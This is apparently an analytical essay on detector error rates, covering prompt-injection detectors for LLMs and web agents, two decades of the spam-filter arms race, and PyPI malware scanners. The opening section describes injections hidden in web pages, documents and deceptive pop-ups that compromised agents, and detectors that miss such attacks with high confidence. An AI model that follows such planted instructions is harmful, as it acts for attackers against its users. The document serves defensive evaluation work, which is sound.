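Newer models do better on NotInject, but *Safety Reconstructed* (September 2026) reports that the error rate still grew with the number of trigger words for three of the models tested. Granite, the worst of them, flagged 1.8% of prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard went from none to 3.5%, which is only four prompts out of 113. Two other models flagged nothing. NotInject had been public for almost two years by then, so some developers may have trained their models on it or on similar sentences. A low error rate on this test is also of little use unless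 the detector catches injections, as LlamaGuard 3 shows.

Web pages pose the same difficulty on a larger scale because they are full of legitimate instructions, such as button labels and help text. Chen and colleagues paired every page containing an injection with a copy without it. The table shows how well several models recognised the injections in the pages' HTML. The detection rates were calculated from the accuracy and false-positive rates in the paper.

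| Detector | Injections caught | Clean pages flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 22.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 66.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 80% | 4.0% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% |

None of the general-purpose models in the table combined a high detection rate with few false alarms. BrowseSafe-Guard, a much smaller model, had an advantage in this test because the researchers had trained it on other pairs from the same collection. Its false-positive rate rose to between 5.8% and 7.4% on the same pages in two other text formats.

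Half the pages in this test contained an injection, so even GPT-6 Astra would have a precision of about 87%. Precision was far lower on the roughly 1.09 million pages from which the researchers built the collection. The deployed agent's classifier or a list of 25 text patterns had flagged these pages, but a panel of three language models confirmed an injection in only 5.3% of them.

### The price of retraining

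When attackers change their methods, a developer can add examples of the new attacks to the training data. This worked very well for the spam filters that Lowd and Meek retrained, but it can also make a detector more likely to flag harmless content that resembles the new attacks.

Li and Liu measured this effect while building InjecGuard. They added just 435 examples to a training set of more than 76,000, to cover injections in formats such as emails, tables, program code and encoded data. The share of injections caught rose from 70.2% to 76.0%, and false alarms on ordinary harmless prompts fell slightly. But the additions made the trigger-word problem considerably worse, raising the share of NotInject prompts flagged from 24.8% to 35.7%.

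Zhang, Zhong and colleagues found a much larger effect in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026). They tested web agents on pages with deceptive pop-ups and counted an agent as compromised if it carried out the attacker's final goal, such as downloading a file. They then retrained an existing detector, WARD, on the attack pages. To measure false alarms, they replaced the deceptive pop-ups with legitimate notices and also used harmless pop-ups from another collection.

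| | Agent that sees only screenshots | Agent that also reads page elements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compromises, original detector | 91.5% | 87.0% |
| Compromises, retrained detector | 0% | 0% |
| False alarms on legitimate notices, original | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| False alarms on legitimate notices, retrained | 38.9% | 76.7% |
| False alarms on other harmless pop-ups, original | 0% | 0% |
| False alarms on other harmless pop-ups, retrained | 45.6% | 42.1% |

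The retrained detector had apparently learned to recognise pop-ups more than deception. The fall to 0% also comes from a static test on the kind of page used for retraining. An attacker who adapted to the new detector might do better, as attackers did against the PDF detectors that Tong and colleagues retrained on a single attack.

Whether retraining is worthwhile depends on what share of pop-ups are malicious. If a compromise does as much harm as 100 interrupted tasks, retraining does more good than harm when more than about one pop-up in 240 is malicious for the agent that sees only screenshots, or about one in 120 for the other agent. Most pop-ups on ordinary websites are cookie notices, sign-in requests and advertisements, so the malicious share that a general-purpose agent sees may well be below these thresholds.

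Retraining can do less harm if the new data also include harmless items that resemble the attacks. Li and Liu ran their detector on each token in its vocabulary separately. A single token cannot be an attack, so every flag was a false alarm caused by that token alone. They generated 1,000 harmless sentences containing the flagged tokens and retrained the detector from scratch with them included in the training data. The share of NotInject prompts flagged fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, while the share of injections caught rose slightly, to 77.4%. Further training the existing detector on the sentences lowered the false-alarm rate only to 31.9%.

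BrowseSafe-Guard's training followed the same principle by pairing each attacked page with its clean copy, so the detector could not use the page's topic or layout to tell them apart. Aghakhani and colleagues similarly got better results for malware by training on packed harmless programs as well as packed malicious ones. This approach requires developers to collect or write harmless examples for every new kind of attack, and there may not be time for that when responding quickly to an outbreak.

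### Misses with high confidence

Detectors usually produce a score between 0 and 1, which a service can treat as the probability of an attack. The service might block prompts with high scores and send those with intermediate scores to a second check. The second check only helps if the attacks that the detector misses tend to get intermediate scores.

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three published detectors of prompt injection (ProtectAI v2 and two sizes of Prompt-Guard-2). For each one, Biswas set a threshold that flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in a standard test set and kept it unchanged for other kinds of content. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the kind of attack. Wherever there were enough misses to measure, the detectors' average confidence that a missed attack was harmless was between 0.99 and 1.00.

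Much of that confidence follows from the thresholds, which lay between 0.004 and 0.028. Every missed attack had to score below 0.028, which means more than 97% confidence that it was harmless. It is more telling that between 53% and 84% of attacks fell below the threshold even in the standard test set. A second check limited to scores near the middle of the scale would have caught none of them.

The missed attacks included many that worked. Biswas ran injections hidden in documents against two language models, and about four in ten succeeded. Of those, ProtectAI v2 and the larger Prompt-Guard-2 missed between 53% and 68%, and the smaller Prompt-Guard-2 missed at least 97%.

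On one set of documents, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 had an average error of only 0.06 on a common measure of how far scores differ from true probabilities, but its error on the attacks alone was 0.91. The average was low because the set contained 778 harmless documents and only 60 attacks, so correct low scores on the harmless documents outweighed the errors on attacks. Overall accuracy has the same problem when attacks are rare.

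The false positive rate also varied with the type of content. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1% of harmless prompts in the standard test set, but 40% of harmless emails and tables and 46% of the harmless prompts in NotInject. The two Prompt-Guard-2 detectors flagged 19% and 13% of the NotInject prompts.

The opposite happened when Biswas used a general-purpose language model as the detector. Its threshold also flagged 1% of harmless prompts in the standard set, but it flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents and missed 80% of one group of injections hidden in documents. The model's scores still separated the two kinds of document fairly well, with a random injected document scoring higher than a random harmless one 91% of the time. A lower threshold for documents would have caught more attacks, but a developer would need a sample of harmless documents to know how far to lower it.

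## Twelve years of spam run through six versions of one filter

A long record of real attacks can show how many attackers drop a feature once filters catch it. In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010), Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues studied 2,223,353 messages from the Spam Archive, which Bruce Guenter has built up since 1998 from spam traps, email addresses that exist only to collect spam. They ran every message through six versions of SpamAssassin and compared how old and new rules did on old and new spam.

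The messages date from March 1998 to February 2010. The researchers turned off blacklists and other rules that need outside information, because they could not recover what every blacklist had contained at the time. That left the rules that check a message's text and headers. The table shows how many of these rules each version had.

| Version | Date in the study | Rules | Added | Removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
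| 2.4.3 | October 2002 | 655 | | |
| 2.6.4 | July 2003 | 591 | 283 | 347 |
| 3.0.0 | June 2004 | 463 | 187 | 315 |
| 3.1.0 | June 2005 | 500 | 159 | 122 |
| 3.2.0 | January 2007 | 636 | 367 | 231 |
| 3.3.0 | June 2009 | 475 | 92 | 253 |

The developers removed more than half of the 2002 rules within nine months, and more than half of the 2003 rules by the next version. Many of these rules had probably stopped matching spam, but developers also remove rules that cause false alarms or duplicate others.

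Some of the study's release dates are three to seven months too early, which matters for judging how fast spammers reacted. Apache SpamAssassin's *Partial Release History* gives September 2004 for version 3.0.0, and the project's news page gives September 2005, May 2007 and January 2010 for the three after it.

### How soon the rules lost ground

For each version, Calais Guerra and colleagues calculated how many of its new rules an average message matched each year. This average fell after release for every version except 3.3.0, which was probably too recent to show a decline. It fell most slowly for the 2002 version.

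The researchers also identified which version had the most rules matching each message. By this measure, every version after the first did best on spam from the year before its release. Version 3.2.0 was the best match for more than 65% of the spam from 2006 but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007. Calais Guerra and colleagues concluded that spammers start dropping their old methods as soon as a new version comes out.

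The fall from 65% to 30% is the study's most striking evidence of how quickly spammers adapt, but it is weaker than it looks because "best match" only compares versions. If a message from 2007 matched five rules in version 3.2.0 and six in version 3.3.0, whose developers had seen that year's spam, version 3.3.0 was the best match even if version 3.2.0 still scored the message as spam. Version 3.2.0 also came out in May 2007, so spammers could not have reacted to it during the first third of that year.

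The 2006 spam was also unusual. *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years* (Wang, Irani and Pu, 2013) reports a spike in the same archive's volume that year. Guenter traced the spike to a single trap that accepted mail for any address at its domain, and later disabled the trap because most of its mail duplicated other spam. If much of that mail came from a few senders whose methods version 3.2.0 detected well, disabling the trap would have lowered the version's share in 2007 even if spammers had changed nothing.

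Version 3.2.0 recovered somewhat in 2010. Calais Guerra and colleagues suggested that spammers had gone back to methods that version 3.3.0 detected poorly, which would fit the cycle in Dalvi and colleagues' spam game. A bug is a simpler explanation. Apache SpamAssassin announced on January 1, 2010 that a date rule in versions 3.2.0 to 3.2.5 fired on most mail dated 2010 or later. If Calais Guerra and colleagues ran version 3.2.0 as it shipped, this rule added a match to almost every message from that year.

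### Extinction and coexistence

Four years earlier, in *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (2006), Calton Pu and Steve Webb had named the two main patterns extinction and coexistence. In extinction, a feature falls to zero or almost zero during the study, while in coexistence it remains common to the end although filters detect it. They classed features that fluctuated widely or mixed the two patterns as "complex".

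Irwin and Friedman (2008), in *Spam Construction Trends*, repeated the study with 169,274 messages that mail servers in South Africa received between 2003 and 2007. The table compares the results.

| | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction | 236 features (48%) | 316 features (51%) |
| Coexistence | 64 (13%) | 197 (31%) |
| Complex | 195 (39%) | 111 (18%) |

About half the features went extinct in both studies, but this agreement may be partly luck. Pu and Webb did not publish their exact criteria, so Irwin and Friedman had to invent their own. Under those criteria, a feature is extinct if it hardly ever appeared, or if it is missing from the final month and had not fluctuated widely. Their collection averaged 3,385 messages a month, so a feature found steadily in one spam message in 5,000, which was once enough to qualify a SpamAssassin rule, would be missing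 from an average-sized month about half the time.

Calais Guerra and colleagues looked for both patterns by comparing how common each feature was before and after a version of SpamAssassin began to check for it. These are some of the largest changes in each direction:

| Feature | Year of version | Share of spam before | Share after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invalid Outlook message identifier | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
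| Invalid date | 2002 | 23% | 4% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| HTML with no plain-text copy | 2003 | 28% | 18% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer named like a home connection | 2004 | 1% | 7% |
| Sending computer named after its numerical address | 2007 | 2% | 9% |

A message identifier is a code that mail software attaches to each message. An invalid one is an incidental feature, like the invalid date. Most of the other features that nearly vanished were also formatting mistakes or stock phrases, such as instructions for leaving a mailing list. The researchers list the HTML feature as extinct, but 18% of spam still had it.

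Half of the ten persistent features listed concern the name that a sending computer gives when it connects to a mail server. By then, much spam came from home computers that criminals had infected and rented out. *Spam and the Ongoing Battle for the Inbox* (Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman, 2007) cites a price of $3 per computer per month. If an infected computer gives its real name, that name may look like a home connection's. If it gives a false name, that name won't match the one registered for its address, and SpamAssassin also has a rule for that mismatch. A spammer could avoid both problems by sending through properly registered servers, but those are easier to trace and block.

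The mismatch rule kept catching spam. According to a developer's notes in an Apache SpamAssassin rules file, it hit 34.0% of spam in February 2010 and 38.9% in August 2011. It also hit 7.3% and 3.0% of legitimate mail in those months, because many legitimate mail servers are badly configured. The developer gave it only 0.4 points. Tong and colleagues had the same problem with conserved features in malicious PDF files.

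### Several generations of spam at once

A version's rules decline on average, but the pattern differs greatly between kinds of spam. Calais Guerra and colleagues recorded which of the six versions gave each message at least 5 points, the default threshold for spam. They then used a clustering program to group messages that the versions had treated alike, which produced four groups. The table shows the share of each group that each version caught.

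| Version | Caught by every version (41% of all spam) | Caught from 3.2.0 on (36%) | Caught only by 3.3.0 (12%) | Mostly missed (11%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.4.3 | 57% | 7% | 18% | 17% |
| 2.6.4 | 79% | 6% | 20% | 15% |
| 3.0.0 | 83% | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| 3.1.0 | 88% | 22% | 2% | 2% |
| 3.2.0 | 98% | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| 3.3.0 | 97% | 99% | 100% | 0% |

Together, these figures imply that the oldest version's content rules caught about 30% of the whole archive and the newest version's about 87%. The newest version had an advantage because its developers had seen nearly all this spam. The archive also contains no legitimate mail, so the study cannot show whether the newer versions caught more spam partly by misclassifying more legitimate mail.

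The second group is the best evidence in the study against rapid adaptation. It became the most common kind of spam around 2004, and version 3.2.0 caught practically all of it in 2007. Three years later it still made up almost half of the spam in the traps. The first group, which the researchers call "classical" spam, had fallen by then but still made up about 20%, although even the 2002 version caught more than half of it.

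Spam can therefore match fewer and fewer of a version's rules while the version still catches most of it. A message that would have matched eight rules one year may match only five the next and still score well over 5 points.

Calais Guerra and colleagues inferred that spam comes from many senders at different stages of development. In 2010, version 3.3.0 was the best match for only about 60% of messages, and older versions did better on the rest, though the date bug must account for some of that. The researchers thought some senders used old bulk-mailing software or still believed old methods worked. But nobody traced the messages to their senders, and one sender with several mailing programs could produce the same mixture.

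The fourth group, most of it from before 2002, shows that discarding rules can let old kinds of spam through. Version 3.2.0 caught a third of it and version 3.3.0 caught none. Calais Guerra and colleagues noticed that the developers seemed to write rules only for kinds of spam that made up at least 10% of the total, and that this group had dropped below 10% in 2001. They suggested combining old and new filters so that spammers could not get through by returning to an old method. That would also bring back old false positives, an effect they did not measure.

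### The case for slow change

Terry Sullivan argued in *The Myth of Spam Volatility* (2004) that spam changes much more slowly than people assume. Sullivan ran a collection of spam through SpamAssassin and used principal component analysis to condense the record of which rules each message matched into a few combined scales. According to Calais Guerra and colleagues, two scales retained 86% of the information in that record. The scale with 70% of the information hardly changed over time, while the one with 16% did change.

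Messages sent at the same time thus differed from one another far more than typical spam differed from year to year. This is consistent with several kinds of spam existing side by side. Sullivan (2003) had already described four types in a discussion on an anti-spam research mailing list. Messages varied much less within each type than between types, and only one of the four types looked at all like legitimate mail.

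The collection was small and came from one person. Thomas Juntunen (2004), who supplied it, told the developers of another spam filter that it held about 12,000 messages, everything he had received since late 2000. Calais Guerra and colleagues give the number as 2,500, so Sullivan may have analysed only a sample. The method also misses new tricks that no rule checks for, which makes spam look more stable than it was. Even if the overall mixture is stable, a particular rule can stop being useful, for example when spammers keep sending the same advertisements but no longer put invalid dates on them.

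### Would the features have disappeared anyway?

Developers are most likely to notice a trick, and write a rule for it, when it is common. Suppose that spammers take up a new trick every January and abandon it in December for reasons unrelated to filters. Each trick appears in 10% of that year's spam, and the developers release a rule for it at the end of the year. A before-and-after comparison would then show every trick falling from 10% to nothing right after the release, even though no spammer had reacted to a rule.

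This selection problem affects the results of Calais Guerra and colleagues. The ten features in their list of extinctions each started out in 11% to 28% of spam, while the ten in their list of persistent features started out in 1% to 3%. Part of this difference arises because they ranked features by the change in percentage points, and a feature can't fall by 10 points unless it starts at 10% or more. The same difference would also appear if all the features drifted up and down, with common ones tending to become rarer and rare ones more common.

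Seven of the ten extinctions involve rules in version 2.4.3, the oldest in the study. The researchers treated all 655 of its rules as new in October 2002, but some may have been public for a year by then. They do not say how long the periods before and after each release were, so a fall from 13% to 1% could have taken a few months or most of a decade.

Percentages can also mislead because the volume of spam in the archive grew over the years, and a feature's share falls if other kinds of spam grow faster. If one group of spammers sends 130 messages with capitalised subject lines out of 1,000, and others later raise the total to 13,000, the share drops from 13% to 1% even though the first group still sends 130 such messages.

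Some features also rise and fall repeatedly. Wang and colleagues found that the share of spam containing HTML pages peaked in 2003, 2007 and 2009, with low points in 2006 and 2008. A rule released at any of the peaks would have appeared to work.

The timing is wrong in one of the study's examples. Pu and Webb had seen spammers take up HTML tricks for disguising text in 2003 and slowly give them up from the end of that year, and they credited filters with the decline. Calais Guerra and colleagues found that SpamAssassin's rules for these tricks first appeared in version 3.0.0 and took this as confirmation. But that version came out in September 2004, roughly nine months after the decline began, so its release cannot have started the decline. Spammers may have been reacting to other filters, or to SpamAssassin's development code, which anyone could read before a release.

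A better test would compare features that had a rule with equally common features that had none. The archive might allow this, since running a late version's rules on older spam can show how a feature rose and fell before anybody filtered for it.

### A rule that failed without being released

The results for one experimental rule come close to such a comparison. The rule looked for messages that falsely claimed to come from eBay, and its developer recorded the results in the same Apache SpamAssassin rules file that contains the mismatch rule.

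| Date | Spam hit | Legitimate mail hit | S/O ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 4, 2009 | 0.0684% | 0.0210% | 0.765 |
| February 3, 2010 | 0.0017% | 0.0185% | 0.092 |
| May 17, 2010 | 0.0095% | 0.0246% | 0.278 |

In two months the rule went from mildly useful to worse than useless. Its hits on legitimate mail hardly changed, but spam matched it only one-fortieth as often as before. By May the rule had recovered to about a seventh of its original level.

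Even at its best, the rule was far below the ratio of 0.95 that SpamAssassin normally required for release. Few mail servers, if any, could have been using it, so spammers had little reason to respond. The numbers were also small. Another rule in the file was tested on 302,000 spam messages in 2011. In a collection of that size, this rule's matches would have fallen from about 207 messages to five, and the end of one fraud campaign could explain that drop. If the developer had released the rule in December, the same figures would have looked like very fast adaptation.

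The file also shows that a rule can stay in use after it stops working well. In an undated comment, the developer complains that the rule for subject lines in capitals has an S/O ratio of 0.563 "yet is published". At that ratio, the rule fires on spam at only 1.3 times the rate it fires on legitimate mail.

### A rule followed from its first day

In 2005, SpamAssassin's developers were debating whether to keep new rules secret so they would stay effective longer. For *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005), Mason picked a rule with a well-documented history and counted its hits in every two-hour period from January 2004 to May 2005. The rule checked the format of the marker that separates the parts of a message. Over the whole period, it hit 17.5% of spam and no legitimate mail.

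The rule entered the public code in May 2004 and reached ordinary users with version 3.0.0 that September. If spammers had been reading the code, the rule's hits should have dropped in late May. Instead, they stayed about level for the four months before release, then declined very slowly. The rule was still catching a good share of spam eight months later.

This test is much more precise than a yearly average because it separates publication from release, but it covers only one rule, which Mason chose to show that some rules last. Mason suspected that many spammers used pirated mailing software and could not get updates, and that SpamAssassin was a minor target next to the filters at AOL, then one of the largest email providers. The marker's format was incidental, but to change it, a spammer had to know that it mattered and be able to alter the software.

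### Faster reactions at Hotmail

Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman describe a very different pace at Hotmail, Microsoft's email service. In 2003, 5% of the spam sent there contained ordinary letters written as HTML character codes. Legitimate mail seldom contains these codes, so the feature was a good base-rate heuristic. Shortly after Hotmail and other providers began to detect it, spammers stopped using it, and by 2004 it appeared in 0% of spam. Over the same period, the share of spam that used another way of disguising words rose from 7% to 15%. This method took many forms, some hard to detect.

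These figures have the same selection problem as the SpamAssassin data, but the second trick provides a rough comparison. Spammers used both tricks for the same purpose, at the same provider and in the same year, and gave up the one that filters could easily catch. A general decline in disguised words would not easily explain that difference.

Hotmail also tried some techniques that had worked well on years of old mail, but spammers adapted to them within a week of deployment. Goodman and colleagues don't say how many techniques this happened to or how much detection fell. They do explain that spammers could adapt so quickly because anyone could open a Hotmail account and send it test messages until one got through. Some spammers watched their test accounts during a mailing and changed their methods before it finished. Spammers get less feedback from a SpamAssassin user's mail server and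 can reach fewer people through it, so they have less to gain from studying it, as the earlier models of high-volume senders would predict.

A week at Hotmail and more than eight months for Mason's rule are therefore compatible. Calais Guerra and colleagues could not have detected the difference, because a reaction in one week looks much like one in ten months in a yearly average. Their spam traps also received mail meant for anyone, so we can learn little from them about campaigns designed for one provider.

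Spammers who adapt quickly do not necessarily gain on the filters. Goodman and colleagues report that filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on mail even a few weeks older. Yet when they tested old and new filters on old and new mail, the age of the mail made no material difference to performance. They left open whether spam was becoming harder to filter or spammers were only rotating their methods. *The evolution of spam and SpamAssassin*, an undergraduate project at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, likewise found that SpamAssassin was about as effective at the end of two years as at the start, and that both the filter and the spam had changed over that time.

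### Spam since 2010

By 2013 the archive had grown to 5.1 million messages. Wang and colleagues found that simple text messages, rather than messages in several parts, made up about half of spam until 2010 but more than 80% in the first half of 2013. The most common subject had changed from medical products to fake notices about online accounts. They did not run the messages through successive filters, so they could only guess which changes were reactions to filters.

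*Methods for Analyzing the Evolution of Email Spam* (Bhuthegowda, 2018) extended the period to 2016, training classifiers on one year's spam and testing them on other years. All the legitimate mail came from the Enron collection, which dates from around 2000. A classifier trained on later spam could therefore do well partly by separating new mail from old, much as DREBIN could separate apps by the store they came from.

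All of this spam predates the language models that can now write spam. A model can reword an advertisement at almost no cost, so stock phrases are probably even easier to drop than they were in 2003. Rewording doesn't fix a malformed header or change the fact that a message came from an infected home computer, though a spammer might also use a model to repair the mailing software. Researchers produced the GPT-3.5 messages that confused most of the filters tested by Hotoğlu and colleagues, so those messages don't show how many spammers have changed their methods or how soon they did so.

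## Rules in use against encoded scripts, macros and software packages

In the earlier example, the 0.1% rate at which the encoded-blob rule flagged harmless items was invented. The real rate depends on how often harmless code contains encoded data. Programmers encode data for ordinary reasons, such as storing an image inside a script. A compression library needs compressed files for testing, and the attacker behind the 2024 XZ Utils backdoor hid code in such files.

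Researchers have mostly measured obfuscation instead of blobs. Obfuscating code means rewriting it so that it is hard for people to understand and for scanners to analyze, for example by encoding parts of it. Rennhard and colleagues at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences argued that few scripts are both harmless and obfuscated, because the only legitimate reason to obfuscate a script is to protect intellectual property. But in *NOFUS* (2011), Kaplan, Livshits and colleagues wrote that large quantities of harmless JavaScript on the web were obfuscated. Both claims can be true, because even a small share of the web's scripts is a large number.

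### Obfuscated scripts on ordinary websites

In *Anything to Hide?* (2019), Skolka, Staicu and Pradel downloaded scripts from the 100,000 most popular websites and trained a neural network to recognise minified code, which has short names and no unnecessary spaces so that pages load faster, and obfuscated code, which hides how it works. In *Statically Detecting JavaScript Obfuscation and Minification Techniques in the Wild*, Moog, Demmel and colleagues later did the same for more popular websites and for npm, the main repository of JavaScript packages.

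| Source of scripts | Minified or obfuscated | Obfuscated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top 100,000 websites (Skolka and colleagues) | 38.5% | 0.67% |
| Top 10,000 websites, 2020 (Moog and colleagues) | 68.6% | 0.40% |
| Top 10,000 npm packages, 2020 (Moog and colleagues) | 8.7% | 0.25% |

A rule that flagged all hard-to-read code would be useless on websites. A rule that could tell obfuscation from minification would flag less than 1% of scripts, which is still 2.5 to 7 times the rate in the invented example. At that rate, with one malicious item in 10,000, the encoded-blob rule's precision before attackers adapt would fall from 5.7% to between 0.9% and 2.3%.

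Obfuscation is only a rough proxy for large blobs, since some obfuscated code has no blob and some unobfuscated scripts do, such as those with an embedded image. Skolka and colleagues left out scripts over 40 kilobytes, about a fifth of those they downloaded, and large blobs are most likely to be in large files. Moog and colleagues included files of up to 2 megabytes and found no more obfuscation, so the 40-kilobyte limit may not have mattered much.

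Some of the obfuscated scripts may also have been unwanted. When Skolka and colleagues ran 2,924 of them, 341 accessed the object that holds a site's cookies, and a few appeared to identify visitors by their browser details. Others seemed to contain ordinary library functions. The researchers did not sort the scripts into harmless and malicious, so 0.67% is not strictly a hit rate for harmless scripts.

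The rate also depends on whether scripts or whole sites are counted. An average website in the 2019 study loaded about 27 scripts. If each had an independent 0.67% chance of being obfuscated, about one site in six would have at least one obfuscated script. A browser that blocked a whole site for one such script would therefore disrupt far more browsing than the rate per script suggests.

### Obfuscation in malicious scripts

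Moog and colleagues also examined three collections of malicious JavaScript from 2015 to 2017. Using their classifier, they classified 29%, 66% and 73% of the scripts in the respective collections as minified or obfuscated. Since 68.6% of the scripts on popular websites were also minified or obfuscated, they concluded that neither technique indicates malice.

That conclusion is convincing for minification and obfuscation together, but less so for obfuscation alone. If only a tenth of malicious scripts were obfuscated, obfuscation would still be 25 times as common among them as among scripts on popular websites, which is above the ratio of 19 that SpamAssassin requires. But a rule based on obfuscation would then miss nine in ten malicious scripts. Moog and colleagues reviewed 100 malicious scripts that their classifier had labeled unaltered. They confirmed that 25 were unaltered and found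 that in another 57 only the names of variables and functions had been changed.

A rule that caught every obfuscated package would still miss about half of the malicious packages on PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages, and on similar repositories. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020) reports that 49% of the malicious packages it examined used some kind of obfuscation, most often an encoding.

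### Obfuscated PowerShell

PowerShell is a scripting language that administrators use to manage Windows computers, and attackers use it too. Bohannon and Holmes based *Revoke-Obfuscation* on the observation that obfuscation defeats rules that look for known commands but also makes a script look unlike normal code. Graham had noticed the same thing about disguised words in spam.

Researchers collected about 408,000 public PowerShell scripts and reviewed about 7,000 by hand. To get enough obfuscated examples, they ran ordinary scripts through three obfuscation tools, so the final mix of 5,674 clean and 5,590 obfuscated scripts does not show how common obfuscation is in everyday PowerShell.

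The first test compared the frequency of each character in a script with the average for public scripts. It caught 37% of the obfuscated scripts with a precision of 89%, which implies it flagged about 4.5% of the clean ones. If only 1% of scripts were obfuscated, its precision would be about 8%.

They then trained a classifier on 4,098 features of each script. It missed about a tenth as many obfuscated scripts and raised half as many false alarms. If 1% of scripts were obfuscated, about 30% of its alarms would be correct. The test may overstate its accuracy, because most of the obfuscated scripts in the test came from the same tools as those in the training data.

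Even a correct flag shows only that a script is disguised. As with packed program files, showing that it is malicious requires separate evidence. Bohannon and Holmes recommended that a flag start a second investigation into what the script is for.

### Three scanners on the Python Package Index

Anyone can upload a package to PyPI, and a malicious one can run code on a developer's computer as soon as the developer installs it. PyPI began a trial of automatic malware checks in 2020, and administrators switched them off two years later.

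*A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches* (Vu, Newman and Meyers, 2022; published in 2023 as *Bad Snakes*) tested PyPI's checks, which had four rules; Microsoft's OSS Detect Backdoor, which had 41; and Bandit4Mal, which had 45. The rules looked for code that is common in malware, such as code that contacts another computer or starts another program during installation.

The researchers ran the scanners on 168 malicious packages, 1,430 popular ones and 986 chosen at random. They first scanned only setup.py, a script that can run during installation, and then every Python file. The table shows the share of packages that triggered at least one rule.

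| Scanner and files scanned | Malicious | Popular | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PyPI's checks, setup.py | 58.9% | 33.2% | 14.9% |
| OSS Detect Backdoor, setup.py | 50.6% | 41.7% | 33.1% |
| Bandit4Mal, setup.py | 66.7% | 79.5% | 70.2% |
| PyPI's checks, all files | 85.7% | 94.2% | 67.8% |
| OSS Detect Backdoor, all files | 85.1% | 96.6% | 77.2% |
| Bandit4Mal, all files | 90.5% | 96.6% | 84.6% |

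Bandit4Mal flagged malicious packages less often than harmless ones when it scanned only setup.py. When the three scanners read every file, each flagged popular packages more often than malicious ones. The popular packages averaged about 115 Python files and the malicious ones about eight, so the popular packages had many more chances to trigger a rule.

The lowest benign hit rate in the table is 14.9%, for PyPI's checks on randomly chosen packages. PyPI received about 20,000 new releases a week, and its administrators removed about 20 malicious packages a week. At those rates, the checks would raise about 3,000 false alarms a week, and only about one flagged release in 250 would be malicious.

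Vu and colleagues tried requiring several alerts before flagging a package. Three alerts seemed to give the best balance, but false alarms remained common. No malicious package triggered more than three alerts from PyPI's checks on setup.py, so any higher threshold would have missed them all.

The rule that fired most often on harmless packages looked for metaprogramming, code that creates or changes other code. Two rules that looked for code starting other programs fired about as often on harmless packages as on malicious ones. Network activity during installation was a better sign of malice. A scanner that counted only alerts for that activity might have done better, but the researchers did not test one.

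Other researchers had found and kept the 168 malicious packages. PyPI administrators told Vu and colleagues that they removed about 100 malicious packages a month, so the sample may not be representative of the malware on PyPI. The random packages may also have included undetected malware, but Vu and colleagues calculated that this could change the false-positive rate by only about one percentage point.

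### What PyPI's administrators would accept

Vu and colleagues also interviewed two members of PyPI's maintainer community and one academic security researcher, for about an hour each, in the summer of 2022. This is a small sample, but fewer than ten people were directly involved in scanning PyPI for malware.

The administrators considered a false-positive rate of 0.01% too high. They wanted at most 0.001% for a scanner that checks packages after publication, and an even lower rate for one that blocks packages before publication, because a developer whose package is blocked must be able to appeal. Axelsson had calculated the same rate of 0.001%, or one in 100,000, for an intrusion detector.

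This strictness is needed because PyPI's administrators were willing to spend only about 20 minutes a week on malware reports. At a minute each, the 20 malicious packages already take up all of that time, so even the two false alarms a week from a rate of 0.01% would exceed it. A scanner with PyPI's best measured rate would need about 50 hours a week.

As with Axelsson's target, confirming that a scanner met the limit would require about 300,000 harmless packages, or 15 weeks of new releases, but Vu and colleagues had 2,416.

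The administrators were much less worried about missing malicious packages. They believed that a skilled attacker could get past any automatic check, and wanted mainly to remove the steady flow of crude attacks. Many malicious packages had almost no real downloads, so missing one often did little harm. The administrators also ruled out scanners that run a package to see what it does, because they lacked the engineers to maintain a secure test environment.

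Outside researchers and security companies do most of the scanning. They sort through the false alarms themselves and report what they find, in return for publicity. The administrators did not want to pay for reports, because someone might plant malware and then report it. Vu and colleagues thought that an outside researcher might accept a false-positive rate of 15%. Whether the rules are useful therefore depends on who has to check the flags.

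### Newer package scanners

Rule-based scanners are still known for false alarms. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) cites false-positive rates of 15% to 30% for existing tools on PyPI and attributes them to simple patterns that ignore context. *Towards Robust Detection of Open Source Software Supply Chain Poisoning Attacks* (2024) notes that many harmless packages also contain obfuscated code and use the network. Its scanner runs each package and monitors its behavior, an approach that PyPI's administrators had ruled out.

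Other scanners use encoding as one piece of evidence among many. *On the Feasibility of Cross-Language Detection of Malicious Packages* (Ladisa, Ponta and colleagues, 2023) describes a scanner trained on 141 features. To recognise encoded text, the scanner replaces each character with its type (lower-case letter, capital, digit or symbol) and measures how mixed the result is. Encoded text produces a more varied sequence than an ordinary word, whose characters are all of one type. In ten days, the scanner helped the researchers find 58 previously unknown malicious packages among 31,292 from npm and PyPI.

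Two recent studies report the false alarms raised in scans of nearly every package uploaded to PyPI over several weeks. *MalGuard* (2025) covers December 21, 2024 to January 28, 2025. For *One Detector Fits All* (2025), Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues scanned packages for 37 days with a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of harmless ones.

| | *MalGuard* | Montaruli and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
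| Packages scanned | 64,348 | 91,949 |
| Malicious packages found | 113 | about 92 |
| False alarms | 31 | about 81 |
| Precision | 78% | 53% |
| Benign hit rate | 0.05% | 0.09% |
| Minutes of review a week, at one per flag | 26 | 33 |

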